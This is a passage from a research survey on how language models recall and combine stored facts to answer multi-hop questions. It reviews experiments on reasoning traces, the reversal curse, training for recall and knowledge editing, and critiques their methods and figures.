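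The missing written steps do not fully explain the low scores. When Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, using invented names so the models could not rely on memory, the models answered every two-hop question correctly with reasoning still off. So they could combine two facts without writing anything down, as long as they did not also have to recall them. All of these models were open, and the strongest closed models of late 2026 may do better without written steps.

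### When a fact is available only on its own

The weak point of the paired design is that a model may recall a fact only when asked for it alone. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested for this directly in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. Their example is a model that can answer "When was Einstein born?" but gets the date wrong when it writes about his life.

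They took 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them among the most viewed and half among the least, and wrote five factual questions about each. They then asked 16 models each question alone and all five in one longer query. None of the five answers depended on another, so the longer queries were not multi-hop, and a model that got a fact right alone but wrong in the longer query was not failing to combine facts.

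Almost all the models were more accurate on the short questions. For 22% to 27% of the facts, a model was right in one format and wrong in the other, and in these cases the model was usually right on the short question. In the longer queries, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% on the first fact requested to 30.1% on the fifth. Some of that decline may come from the order of the facts, if the later ones were also harder to answer alone.

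Grading errors make the amount of disagreement less certain than it looks. A second model graded the answers and agreed with a human on 92.0% of the short ones and 94.8% of the long ones. If its errors were independent, they alone could make the two formats appear to disagree on about 12% of facts. But the errors would not obviously favor the short answers, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. The tested models were also small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may recall facts more reliably.

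Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that an answer was more likely to be right after other right answers. After four correct facts in a row, the fifth was right 57% of the time, but after three wrong ones, the next was right only 24% of the time. They treat this as momentum within the response. A simpler explanation is that the articles differ in difficulty. Four right answers suggest a famous subject, and the model probably knows the fifth fact about it too.

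### Checking that the facts are stable

The obvious fix is to make the single-hop test stricter. *Composition Collapse* asked the model for each fact in four different wordings. It kept a question only if the model was right every time and also answered each hop correctly in the form the whole question required. The 390 questions were about the dates of historical events, and some asked the model to put four events in order. The models were small (7 to 13 billion parameters) and answered without documents.

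This second check removed between 15% and 44% of the questions that the ordinary paired design would have kept, but the failure rate fell by only 2.5 to 9.8 points, and most of the failures remained. So facts that a model can state under one wording but not another explain some of the gap in this experiment, but not most of it. A model that can state a date under all four wordings may still fail to recall it when it also has to deal with seven other dates.

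More written reasoning removed a larger share of the failures. When Alibaba's Qwen3-8B could write at most four short sentences of reasoning before answering, it failed 56.8% of the four-fact questions and 92.3% of the eight-fact questions that passed both checks. When the researchers turned on its trained reasoning mode, with up to 16,000 tokens, the failure rates fell to 28.6% and 23.1%. The samples were tiny. Of the failures that could be compared directly, the reasoning mode fixed 13 of 18 with four facts, 7 of 10 with six, and 3 of 4 with eight.

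The remaining failures depended heavily on the kind of question. With reasoning on, the model failed only 4.0% of the questions that asked it to put events in order, but 53.1% of those that asked which event came after another. The second task should be easier, so its high failure rate is a reason to check the questions themselves. The published example asks which of four events happened after the signing of Magna Carta in 1215, and two of the options are correct, the Black Death and the invention of the printing press. If the gold answers to such questions list only one event, some of the failures are due to errors in the test.

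The researchers checked for such faults in 251 failures from two related sets of shorter questions. They attributed 70 (28%) to scoring or formatting, where the model's reasoning was largely correct. They classed the other 181 as genuine failures to combine facts, most often because the model confused the order of events.

Even that second figure is probably too high. One of the five examples printed as genuine failures asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. Qwen3-8B answered with Yuri Gagarin's flight on Vostok 1, but the gold answer was the Cuban Missile Crisis. Gagarin flew in 1961, between Sputnik's launch in 1957 and the landing in 1969, so the model's answer is also right. Another example asks for an event between the invention of the light bulb and the end of the First World War. Its gold answer is the French Revolution, which began in 1789, before the light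 bulb was invented.

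## Switching reasoning on and off to measure recall

When a model states two facts separately but misses the question that combines them, the paired design does not show whether it failed to recall a fact or failed to use it. In another kind of experiment, researchers ask about one fact at a time, with the model's reasoning switched on and then off. These questions require no combining and little planning, so if written steps still raise the score, they are probably helping the model to recall.

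### Stored facts that models fail to state

Calderon and colleagues compared recall with reasoning on and off using WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. Two are the encoding tests described earlier, in which the model sees the original passage up to the fact. Four ask for the fact without the passage, and the other four are multiple-choice versions of those. Thirteen models answered every question eight times in each mode, giving more than four million answers.

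Each fact then gets one of five profiles for each model. The table gives the share of facts with each profile for two leading 2025 models and for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
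| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Failed the encoding tests, but known with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. With reasoning off, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. Reasoning cut those shares to 11% and 12%. Missing knowledge therefore explains few of the remaining errors. For Gemini 3 Pro, recall failures outnumbered encoding failures by almost seven to one.

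Making a model larger mainly helped it store more facts. Between the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) and the largest (27 billion), encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger model failed to recall many of the facts it had newly stored.

Rare facts show the same split between encoding and recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without reasoning, though, it recalled 85% of the popular facts it had encoded and only 63% of the rare ones. Reasoning added 11 points for popular facts and 20 for rare ones. Multi-hop questions often pass through obscure people and places, so reasoning should help with them more than this test's average suggests.

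Reasoning could also have helped by letting the model deduce an answer from other facts or by giving it more chances to guess. The main evidence against this is that reasoning helped more with facts the model had encoded. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they did not know directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. For the best models, the second figure is based on very few facts (about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro), but the pattern held across models. It also fits Gu and colleagues' finding on Omanic that chain-of-thought cannot replace missing facts.

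Faulty questions probably explain little of this. Calderon and colleagues reread all 237 facts for which four leading models all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them. They also checked 50 facts where three of the four models had failed and found 3 errors.

A bigger worry is that the definitions make it much easier for a fact to count as encoded than as known. A fact is encoded if it passes either test, but known only if the model answers all four questions correctly, including the two in reverse. Counting only questions in the original direction gives a fairer comparison, and by that measure GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts without reasoning.

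The encoding test is also purely behavioural. The passage before the fact is typically about 100 words long and may help a model guess the fact. In one example, about the Scottish band Love and Money, the passage names three founding members and the model must supply the fourth. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that should be hard to guess from the passage, but a model with only a weak trace of the fact might still pass. Passing shows that the right cue can bring the fact out, but it doesn't show that the fact is firmly stored.

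### Hops that run against the direction of learning

A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to produce A when asked about B. Berglund and colleagues (2024) called this the reversal curse. It follows from how these models learn to predict text from left to right. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, the sentence "A is B" gives a model practice at producing B after seeing A, but no direct practice at producing A after seeing B.

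Multi-hop questions are probably prone to this, because they replace the name of the bridge entity with a description. In "Who sang for the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?", the first hop goes from the club to Oasis, which is the reverse of the usual order if most texts name Oasis before the club. The *Jaws* question is easier in this respect, because articles about the film name it before its director.

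In WikiProfile, with reasoning off, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Turning reasoning on shrank the gap from 9 points to 2. So the reversal curse is now fairly mild for a strong model recalling real facts, even without reasoning.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what a reverse failure shows. Calderon and colleagues found that when models could choose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and were easier for nine of the 13 models. They conclude that models store the link in both directions and have trouble only with recalling it.

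But a model can answer a reverse multiple-choice question even if it has learned the fact only in the forward direction. One question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that has learned only that Love and Money's bassist was Paterson can recall each band's bassist and choose the band whose bassist was Paterson.

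Experiments with invented facts also point to separate storage. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" and then asked for the name from the description. Ordinary left-to-right training gave scores near zero. Training models to fill in hidden words gave scores of 86% for one small model and 45% for another. When the researchers stopped hiding the name, so that the model never had to predict it, the score fell to zero.

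They then compared the models' internal activity for each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, as if the model had stored two facts. The models were small (the larger had 4 billion parameters), and the analysis could detect only simple, linear connections. Still, the result suggests that a model that has seen a fact in only one direction may have nothing stored for the other. Facts in Wikipedia usually appear in many other places, often in both orders, which would explain why leading models do so much better on real facts than small models do on invented ones.

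A model that can recall a description from a name, but not the name from the description, can work around this by reasoning in written steps. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash invented facts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about them. When asked to name a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model goes through the names it has learned one at a time in its reasoning trace. It recalls that Cassidy Hammond was an architect and Tessa Montgomery a hoverboard racer, rejects both and continues. Each check goes from name to description, the direction in which the model learned the facts.

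This method made the model much more accurate than it was without reasoning, when it failed even with 16 tries. It still did far worse than when it had all the facts in its prompt. The method works only if the model produces the right name, and the model often made mistakes when checking. The set had only 120 names, and the researchers had given the model practice at producing them.

The same trained model did much better when it could reach an answer by joining two facts in the direction it had learned them. For example, with real words in place of the invented ones, it would learn that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, then work out that dogs are warm-blooded. It did about as well on these questions as it did with all the facts in its prompt, so in this experiment a single backward hop was harder than two forward ones.

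### Why writing helps with a single fact

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps even when there is nothing to work out. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They asked each model 1,000 closed-book questions from SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues' cleaned version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills simple templates with names.

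They measured success with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. To estimate it, they sampled 100 answers to each question. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are right, the estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For example, a model that is right 5 times out of 100 has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@10 of about 42%. A high pass@*k* at large *k* means the model can produce the right answer, even if it seldom does so on the first try.

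Reasoning raised pass@*k* for every model on both question sets. The gain often grew with the number of tries (*k*), and reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA Verified at some values of *k*. With reasoning, the models therefore gave some correct answers that they almost never gave without it.

This measure could rise even if reasoning merely made the answers more varied, because a model would then hit more right answers by luck, especially when the answer is a year. On WikiProfile, however, Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, reasoning also raised the share of questions answered correctly nearly every time, which more varied guessing would not do. In the Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters or more, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, reasoning raised the share answered correctly at least once but lowered the share answered correctly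 nearly every time. Prompted and trained reasoning may therefore help recall in different ways, although the models differ in other respects too.

Gekhman and colleagues then tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that a longer trace helps whatever it contains, because the model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token and so does more before it has to answer. They call this a computational buffer. To test it, they replaced each trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again.

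With this meaningless filler, accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching on reasoning mode. When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with it. Its real trace had only restated the question and planned a web search it could not carry out, and the model also gave the right year with the filler.

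On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew with its length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. No amount of filler matched real reasoning across the full range of tries, so the content of the reasoning trace must matter too.

The second explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall, which they call factual priming. They used a model to extract the facts from each trace and delete any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They gave the remaining list to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. Gemini did clearly better with the list than with meaningless text of the same length, and the short list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning as measured by pass@*k*.

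When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra, the right answer. When the researchers deleted the statement about the tenth king and supplied the rest of the list, the model still answered Birendra with reasoning off. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

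The filter removed only statements that explicitly linked the answer to the question, because a trace may mention the answer in passing while the model is recalling other things. Some lists may therefore have contained the answer's name. That would make the task partly recognition, which WikiProfile's multiple-choice results show is easier than recall for reverse questions.

Gekhman and colleagues also checked whether reasoning helped more on questions that need several steps. SimpleQA Verified labels some questions as multi-step or as requiring reasoning, and they found no sign that these gained more than the simple ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the result was compatible with no gain at all on the complex questions. They note that the dataset has few complex questions (903 of the 1,000 are single-hop) and that a proper test would need simple and complex versions of the same question.

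The result suggests that much of the benefit of reasoning on SimpleQA comes from better recall. But it is weak evidence about multi-hop questions in general, since SimpleQA's questions are hard mainly because their facts are obscure. When Detkov and colleagues combined facts that the models already knew, accuracy without written steps was low, so reasoning had far more room to improve it.

### True and false bridge entities

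Better recall helps at every hop of a multi-hop question. Reasoning raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts in the original direction from about 83% to about 95%. If we treat the facts as independent, the chance of recalling both facts in a two-hop question is 69% without reasoning and 90% with it. For four facts, the chances are 47% and 81%. So even if the model never made a mistake in combining facts, it would still miss about one four-hop question in five with reasoning on because it failed to recall a fact.

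Factual priming is one way a reasoning trace might help a model recall the fact that a hop needs. A model that cannot immediately name the director of an obscure film may list its cast, its studio and other films from the same year, and one of these may help it recall the name. But the model generates these facts itself, and some may be false.

Gekhman and colleagues measured how often false facts went with wrong answers. They took the traces from their 100 tries at each question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every extracted fact with a search engine. They checked a small sample of its verdicts by hand and found almost no mistakes. They dropped traces with no facts or with facts that Gemini could not verify, then compared traces whose facts were all true with those with at least one false fact.

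| Question set | Right answers when all facts were true | Right answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Part of this gap must come from question difficulty, since a model that knows little about a subject is likely both to invent details and to get the answer wrong. To allow for that, the researchers compared the two kinds of trace within each question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy with true ones and fitted a line. They would expect a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference, but the slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

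So the effect is much smaller when the question is the same. It may be smaller still, because random error in the accuracy figures on the horizontal axis also pulls a fitted slope below 1, and some of those figures rest on as few as ten traces. The audit makes it plausible that invented facts cause wrong answers, but nobody tested this by inserting a false fact, and the direct effect on single-hop questions looks modest.

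The effect should be larger when the false fact is a bridge entity. In a single-hop question, an invented detail may mislead the model, but the model can still recall the answer directly. A false bridge entity, such as George Lucas in the *Jaws* question, makes the next hop about the wrong person.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) offers more direct evidence that models misstate facts while reasoning that they can state correctly when asked separately. The researchers collected traces that led to wrong answers and had a second model find the faulty step in each. If that step misstated a fact, they asked the original model about that fact in a separate question. In nearly 70% of the faulty traces, the error was a misstated fact that the model got right when asked separately.

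Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the errors in those cases. The reasoning chain may not have caused them either, because the researchers looked only at facts the model had just got wrong, and a model that is right about a fact 60% of the time will often answer correctly when asked again, whatever the context. Either way, most of these errors were recall failures in the sense used here.

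Some researchers argue that reasoning makes models less factual. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) lists several studies in which long traces introduced unsupported claims or amplified early mistakes, including one in which reasoning models invented more facts in long answers. But reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in many ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 312 papers and reports on false statements in reasoning. In the 58 sources it reviews on this point, no comparison established that a change had improved a model's reasoning while making it less factual under matched conditions. Experiments that switch reasoning on and off in the same model suggest that reasoning makes models more factual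 on short factual questions.

### Training models to recall better

If a model already stores the facts, training should be able to make them easier to recall without teaching them. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Reasoning*. They trained models on single-hop questions with reinforcement learning, forbidding written steps and rewarding only right answers. They also removed any test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models could not have learned the answers from those questions.

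Accuracy on three sets of questions rose by an average of about 27% relative to the starting score. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Training it to imitate correct answers left it at 29%, which suggests that the model had to practise finding answers itself.

For the Natural Questions items that each model had failed before training, Yang and colleagues then counted how often the right answer had appeared in 128 tries. Training fixed about half of the failures where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared. When the untrained models got 256 tries, they found the right answer almost as often as the trained ones. Most of the gain therefore came from making the models more likely to give right answers they could already produce. Training hardly changed scores on SimpleQA, however,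 because the models were right on only about 4% to 5% of its questions at the start and so seldom earned a reward.

In a harder test, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on rare facts that it could not state, then tested it on common facts that it also could not state. The subject and answer of each common fact often appear together in a large collection of web text, but the model had missed the fact in three separate runs. After reinforcement learning, it got 10.1% of the common facts right, compared with 0.96% after training on the correct answers. Because the second figure is so low, asking again would not by itself have fixed many of these failures. The model still missed about 90% of the facts after reinforcement learning. Some of them may never have been stored, since the researchers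 could only estimate what the model had seen in training.

They also compared two DeepSeek models on a task closer to a multi-hop question. Each model had to recall the chain of categories above two patent codes and find where the chains met. On the shortest chains, the ordinary model, V3, recalled the path better than the reasoning model, R1 (0.87 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1). R1 scored higher from four links on, and led by 0.11 at six. There were only 20 questions at each length, and the models differ in more than their reasoning, so this is a hint that trained reasoning helps more when there is more to recall.

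Only one of these training studies used a standard multi-hop set. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to reason its way to answers on trivia questions from TriviaQA. They then tested it closed-book on other sets. To allow for differences in wording, they had another model extract a short answer from each response and counted that answer as correct if it contained a gold answer.

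| Question set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The exact-match score on HotpotQA rose much more, from 7.5% to 17.0%. Most of that difference probably comes from the model learning to give short answers in the expected form, which the training rewarded. The 2.1-point gain is the better guide to how much more the model could recall or work out.

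The traces did not look better reasoned after training. They were a little longer, but the trained model often reached the right answer earlier. If HotpotQA's questions had two equally hard hops and the model never failed to combine them, the rise in accuracy from 25.5% to 27.6% would mean it got each hop right about 52.5% of the time, up from 50.5%. Training on trivia had made recall slightly more reliable, but the model still got nearly three quarters of the multi-hop questions wrong.

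## Teaching or editing facts, then asking for their consequences

Researchers seldom know exactly which real facts were in a model's training data. The data may contain the answer to a whole two-hop question, or it may lack one of the facts needed to answer it. To avoid this uncertainty, some researchers teach a model invented facts, and others change a fact that the model already has. They then know what they taught the model and can choose questions whose answers were not in its training data.

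### Invented couples

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They taught these facts by fine-tuning (further training) two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the two facts in a pair never appeared in the same document.

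For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with both a direct answer and one that named the spouse first. For the other 243 pairs, the training data included only the separate facts, and the models were tested on two-hop questions about those pairs.

All four models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the bridge entity, as in "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing", but did no better than chance when they answered directly. The two open models assigned the right city no higher probability than a random city from the other answers, so more attempts would not have helped.

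When Balesni and colleagues removed the examples with written steps from Llama's training, it still learned the separate facts but did much worse on two-hop questions, even when it could write out its steps. The accuracy figures don't show whether it failed to recall a fact or set out the wrong steps. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini when writing out its steps, possibly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service taught GPT-4o the facts less well.

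### Why writing the bridge entity helps

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, from bottom to top, before it produces the next token. To answer the question about Russ's spouse directly, it has to find Hay in the lower layers and then use Hay to find Showing in the layers above.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the trouble comes from the two roles Hay's name plays in training. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce the name as an output, in its last layers. From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to respond to the name as an input, in its first layers. An internal signal that helps the model produce "Hay" may not help it look up Hay's birthplace. Once the model has written "Hay", it reads the name as input and can look up the second fact the way it learned it.

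They also tested a simpler explanation, that the model had stored the two facts in the wrong order. They trained the marriages into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into higher ones, but the model still failed without written steps.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found more direct evidence by changing real facts in three small models. After fine-tuning, the models could state 97% to 100% of the new facts, but they correctly answered only about 30% of 213 two-hop questions whose first hop used a new fact. When the same questions relied on the original facts, the models answered just over half correctly. The models answered all of these questions without writing out steps.

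These errors fit the explanation. After an edit changed the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya's citizenship to Latvia, one model gave the official language of her country as "Latvia", which is the bridge entity. Another edit changed the origin of gelato to Portugal, but the model still gave Rome as the capital of the country gelato came from.

Shi then recorded a model's internal activity as it read the name of the new bridge entity in a neutral sentence, and inserted that activity where the two-hop question described the entity without naming it. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on how the fact had been taught, to about 55%. Inserting the activity for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. So in many failures the model had the second fact and could use it, but lacked the bridge entity in a usable form.

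### Which operations written steps rescue

Multi-hop questions often require a model to use facts, for example to compare two dates. Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2023) studied this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. One such person, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996 and studied Communications. The models learned to state birth dates almost perfectly and to give the correct major about 98% of the time.

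Allen-Zhu and Li also gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score, which the models could learn only from practice questions. To say whether Anya's major is luckier than Sabrina's, a model has to recall both majors and compare their scores. Some models practiced only direct answers, while others also practiced writing the relevant facts first, as in "Communications; Music". The table gives results for models that practiced on 50,000 people and were tested on the other 50,000.

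| Question | Chance | Direct answer | Facts written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was she born in a later month than he was? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is her major's score, modulo 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is her major luckier than his? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Models succeeded at both classification and comparison when they wrote out the facts before answering. Training on examples with the facts written out barely helped a model that then had to answer directly, and its accuracy at comparing majors was only 55.0%.

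The last task also helps distinguish recall errors from reasoning errors. After practice on only 10,000 people, the model wrote each major correctly 82.5% of the time, so it should have had both right for about 68% of pairs, but it gave the correct difference for only 21.6%. Most of its errors therefore came after it had recalled the facts, because it had not yet learned the scores or how to subtract them. With 25,000 people, the figures were about 94% and 89%, and nearly all of these reasoning errors had disappeared.

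Writing out steps did not help models work backward from biographical details to a name. Allen-Zhu and Li gave models every detail of a biography except the name and asked for the person's first name. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the models had practiced such questions about other people. This is the reversal curse again, since every biography began with the name. Writing out the details doesn't help because the model still can't get from them to the name. The models succeeded only when the training text put some details before the name.

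A written step can help if it gives the model another way to reach the answer. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts online have numbers both before and after each verse. *Pride and Prejudice* has no such numbers, and GPT-4 could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. Checking names one by one, as Chaudhry and colleagues' model did, can help in the same way. Strong models have much less trouble with reversed natural facts, as the WikiProfile results showed.

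### Changing one fact in a chain

If a model learns that the British prime minister is now Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson, its answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should also change. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of such questions, with two to four hops. One part uses real changes between 2021 and 2023, and the other uses invented ones, such as making James Watt the creator of *WALL-E*.

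The main tests used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and only questions for which it knew every original fact. Of the methods used to edit its weights, ROME and MEMIT change the layers where a fact seems to be stored, while MEND trains a second network to work out the changes. A question counted as correct if the model answered any of its three wordings correctly. The table shows how often the edited model could state every fact in a chain when asked about each separately, and how often it then answered the whole question correctly when it wrote out its steps.

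| GPT-J | Invented changes: all facts stated | Invented changes: question answered | Real changes: all facts stated | Real changes: question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 100% | 39.5% | 100% | 46.8% |
| ROME | 84.6% | 19.9% | 97.7% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 91.3% | 11.8% | 98.9% | 4.8% |
| MEND | 60.4% | 11.7% | 98.5% | 38.2% |

Writing out the steps usually helped. Without written steps, accuracy with ROME and invented changes was only 7.4%. But the steps did not restore the accuracy the model had before the edit, even though it could state nearly all the facts in the real chains. If it had written the new fact at the right step, it should have done about as well as before.

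The edits are probably the cause, since MEND came close to the original accuracy on real changes and MEMIT did not. GPT-J could also do the task without edits to its weights. Zhong and colleagues kept the changes in a list and had the model split each question into sub-questions and check its answers against the list. It then got 85.9% of the questions about real changes right.

An edit can fail because it works only when the model reads the subject's name. Shi tested AlphaEdit, a newer method of this type, on two-hop questions answered without written steps. Qwen2.5-7B got 58% right when the edited fact was the first hop, whose subject is named in the question, but only 9% when it was the second hop, whose subject is the unnamed bridge entity. *CaKE* (2025) offers a likely explanation, which is that the model may identify the bridge entity only in layers above the edited ones, too late to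 trigger the edit. Writing out the bridge entity's name should remove this obstacle, because the model then processes the name from the bottom layer up.

MQuAKE can also overstate success. In the *WALL-E* example, a second edit moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing, and the question asks where the employer of the film's creator has its headquarters. The model has just been trained to produce the answer, Beijing, so it could answer correctly without the step through James Watt. According to *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025), the final answer is newly taught in 1,852 questions of the benchmark's 3,000-question version. On two-hop questions of this kind, Shi's fine-tuned models scored 81% to 89%, compared with about 30% when the new fact was only an intermediate step.

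### When reasoning models return to the old fact

Reasoning models have more room to write down a new fact, but also more chances to recall the old one. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited one fact at a time in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, let it respond freely, and had a second model judge its answers. Some of the questions about consequences involve other names for the same thing or reversed facts, so not all of them are multi-hop.

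| Method | New fact stated correctly | Consequences answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 36% | 18.0% |
| MEND | 36% | 15.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 8.9% |
| New fact retrieved and put in the prompt | 85% | 41.9% |

The edited model often failed to give the new fact even when asked for it directly. Ren and colleagues found that an edit could make the model produce the right next word, but its reasoning then often reverted to outdated knowledge. Sometimes it also made up a plausible explanation or did not address the question.

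ROME and retrieval both scored about half as high on consequences as on the fact itself. This comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but it suggests that ROME's main problem was getting the model to produce the new fact at all. AlphaEdit scored only about a fifth as high on consequences as on the fact, so there the model seems more able to state the fact than to use it. Missing knowledge probably lowered all the scores, since even the unedited model got only 15.5% on the unrelated questions used to check for side effects.

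Older tests of editing could miss these failures because they used teacher forcing, in which the scorer supplies the words of the desired answer one at a time and checks whether the model predicts the next one. The model therefore never writes a trace. *CRANE* (2026), which studies reasoning models that handle images as well as text, reports an edit that scores about 100% under teacher forcing and 0% when a judge reads the full chain-of-thought.

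The wording of a prompt can also make a model revert to the old fact. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes a model that had learned of a new US president but returned to its original answer when the prompt included the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" A reasoning model could easily write such a cue into its own trace. Such a reversion is a recall failure if the model can state the new fact in other contexts.

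In other cases, the model produces the new fact and then rejects it. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an edit that made William Walker Scranton the child of Kanye West. The edited model began with "William Walker" and added that this was not his real name. Supplying the new fact in the prompt can cause a similar conflict. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that a model may try to resolve the contradiction instead of planning its next sub-question.

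Editing can also damage the model. When Ren and colleagues applied edits one after another, ROME and MEND ended with scores of 1% or less on the new facts and zero on their consequences. After 100 edits with ROME, the model could no longer solve math problems either. After Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on just one new fact, the model kept only 83% of the unrelated facts it had known. A wrong answer after an edit may therefore come from damage to another hop.

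### Invented facts and natural ones

These experiments show what can go wrong, but their error rates may not apply to large models using facts learned from ordinary text. Most of the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. A natural fact usually appears in many training documents, alongside related facts, while an invented one appears in a few set forms. An edited fact also contradicts other things the model has learned, which may be why a model rejects the claim that James Watt created *WALL-E*.

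Balesni and colleagues found that the way a model learns its facts can affect whether it combines them. They taught Llama 3 8B facts linking invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-hop questions that also required a fact the model already knew, such as who created her favorite language. Without written steps, the model answered about 20% correctly, compared with almost none when both facts were invented. It knew only about 65% of the second facts, so 20% is close to a third of what it could have achieved.

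Two other 2026 studies also tested only direct answers. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, small models stated 97% of single facts but answered almost no two-hop questions about people who had never appeared in a combined context during the models' initial training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model on symbolic facts and found that it failed on two-hop questions when the second fact had never been part of such a question in training.

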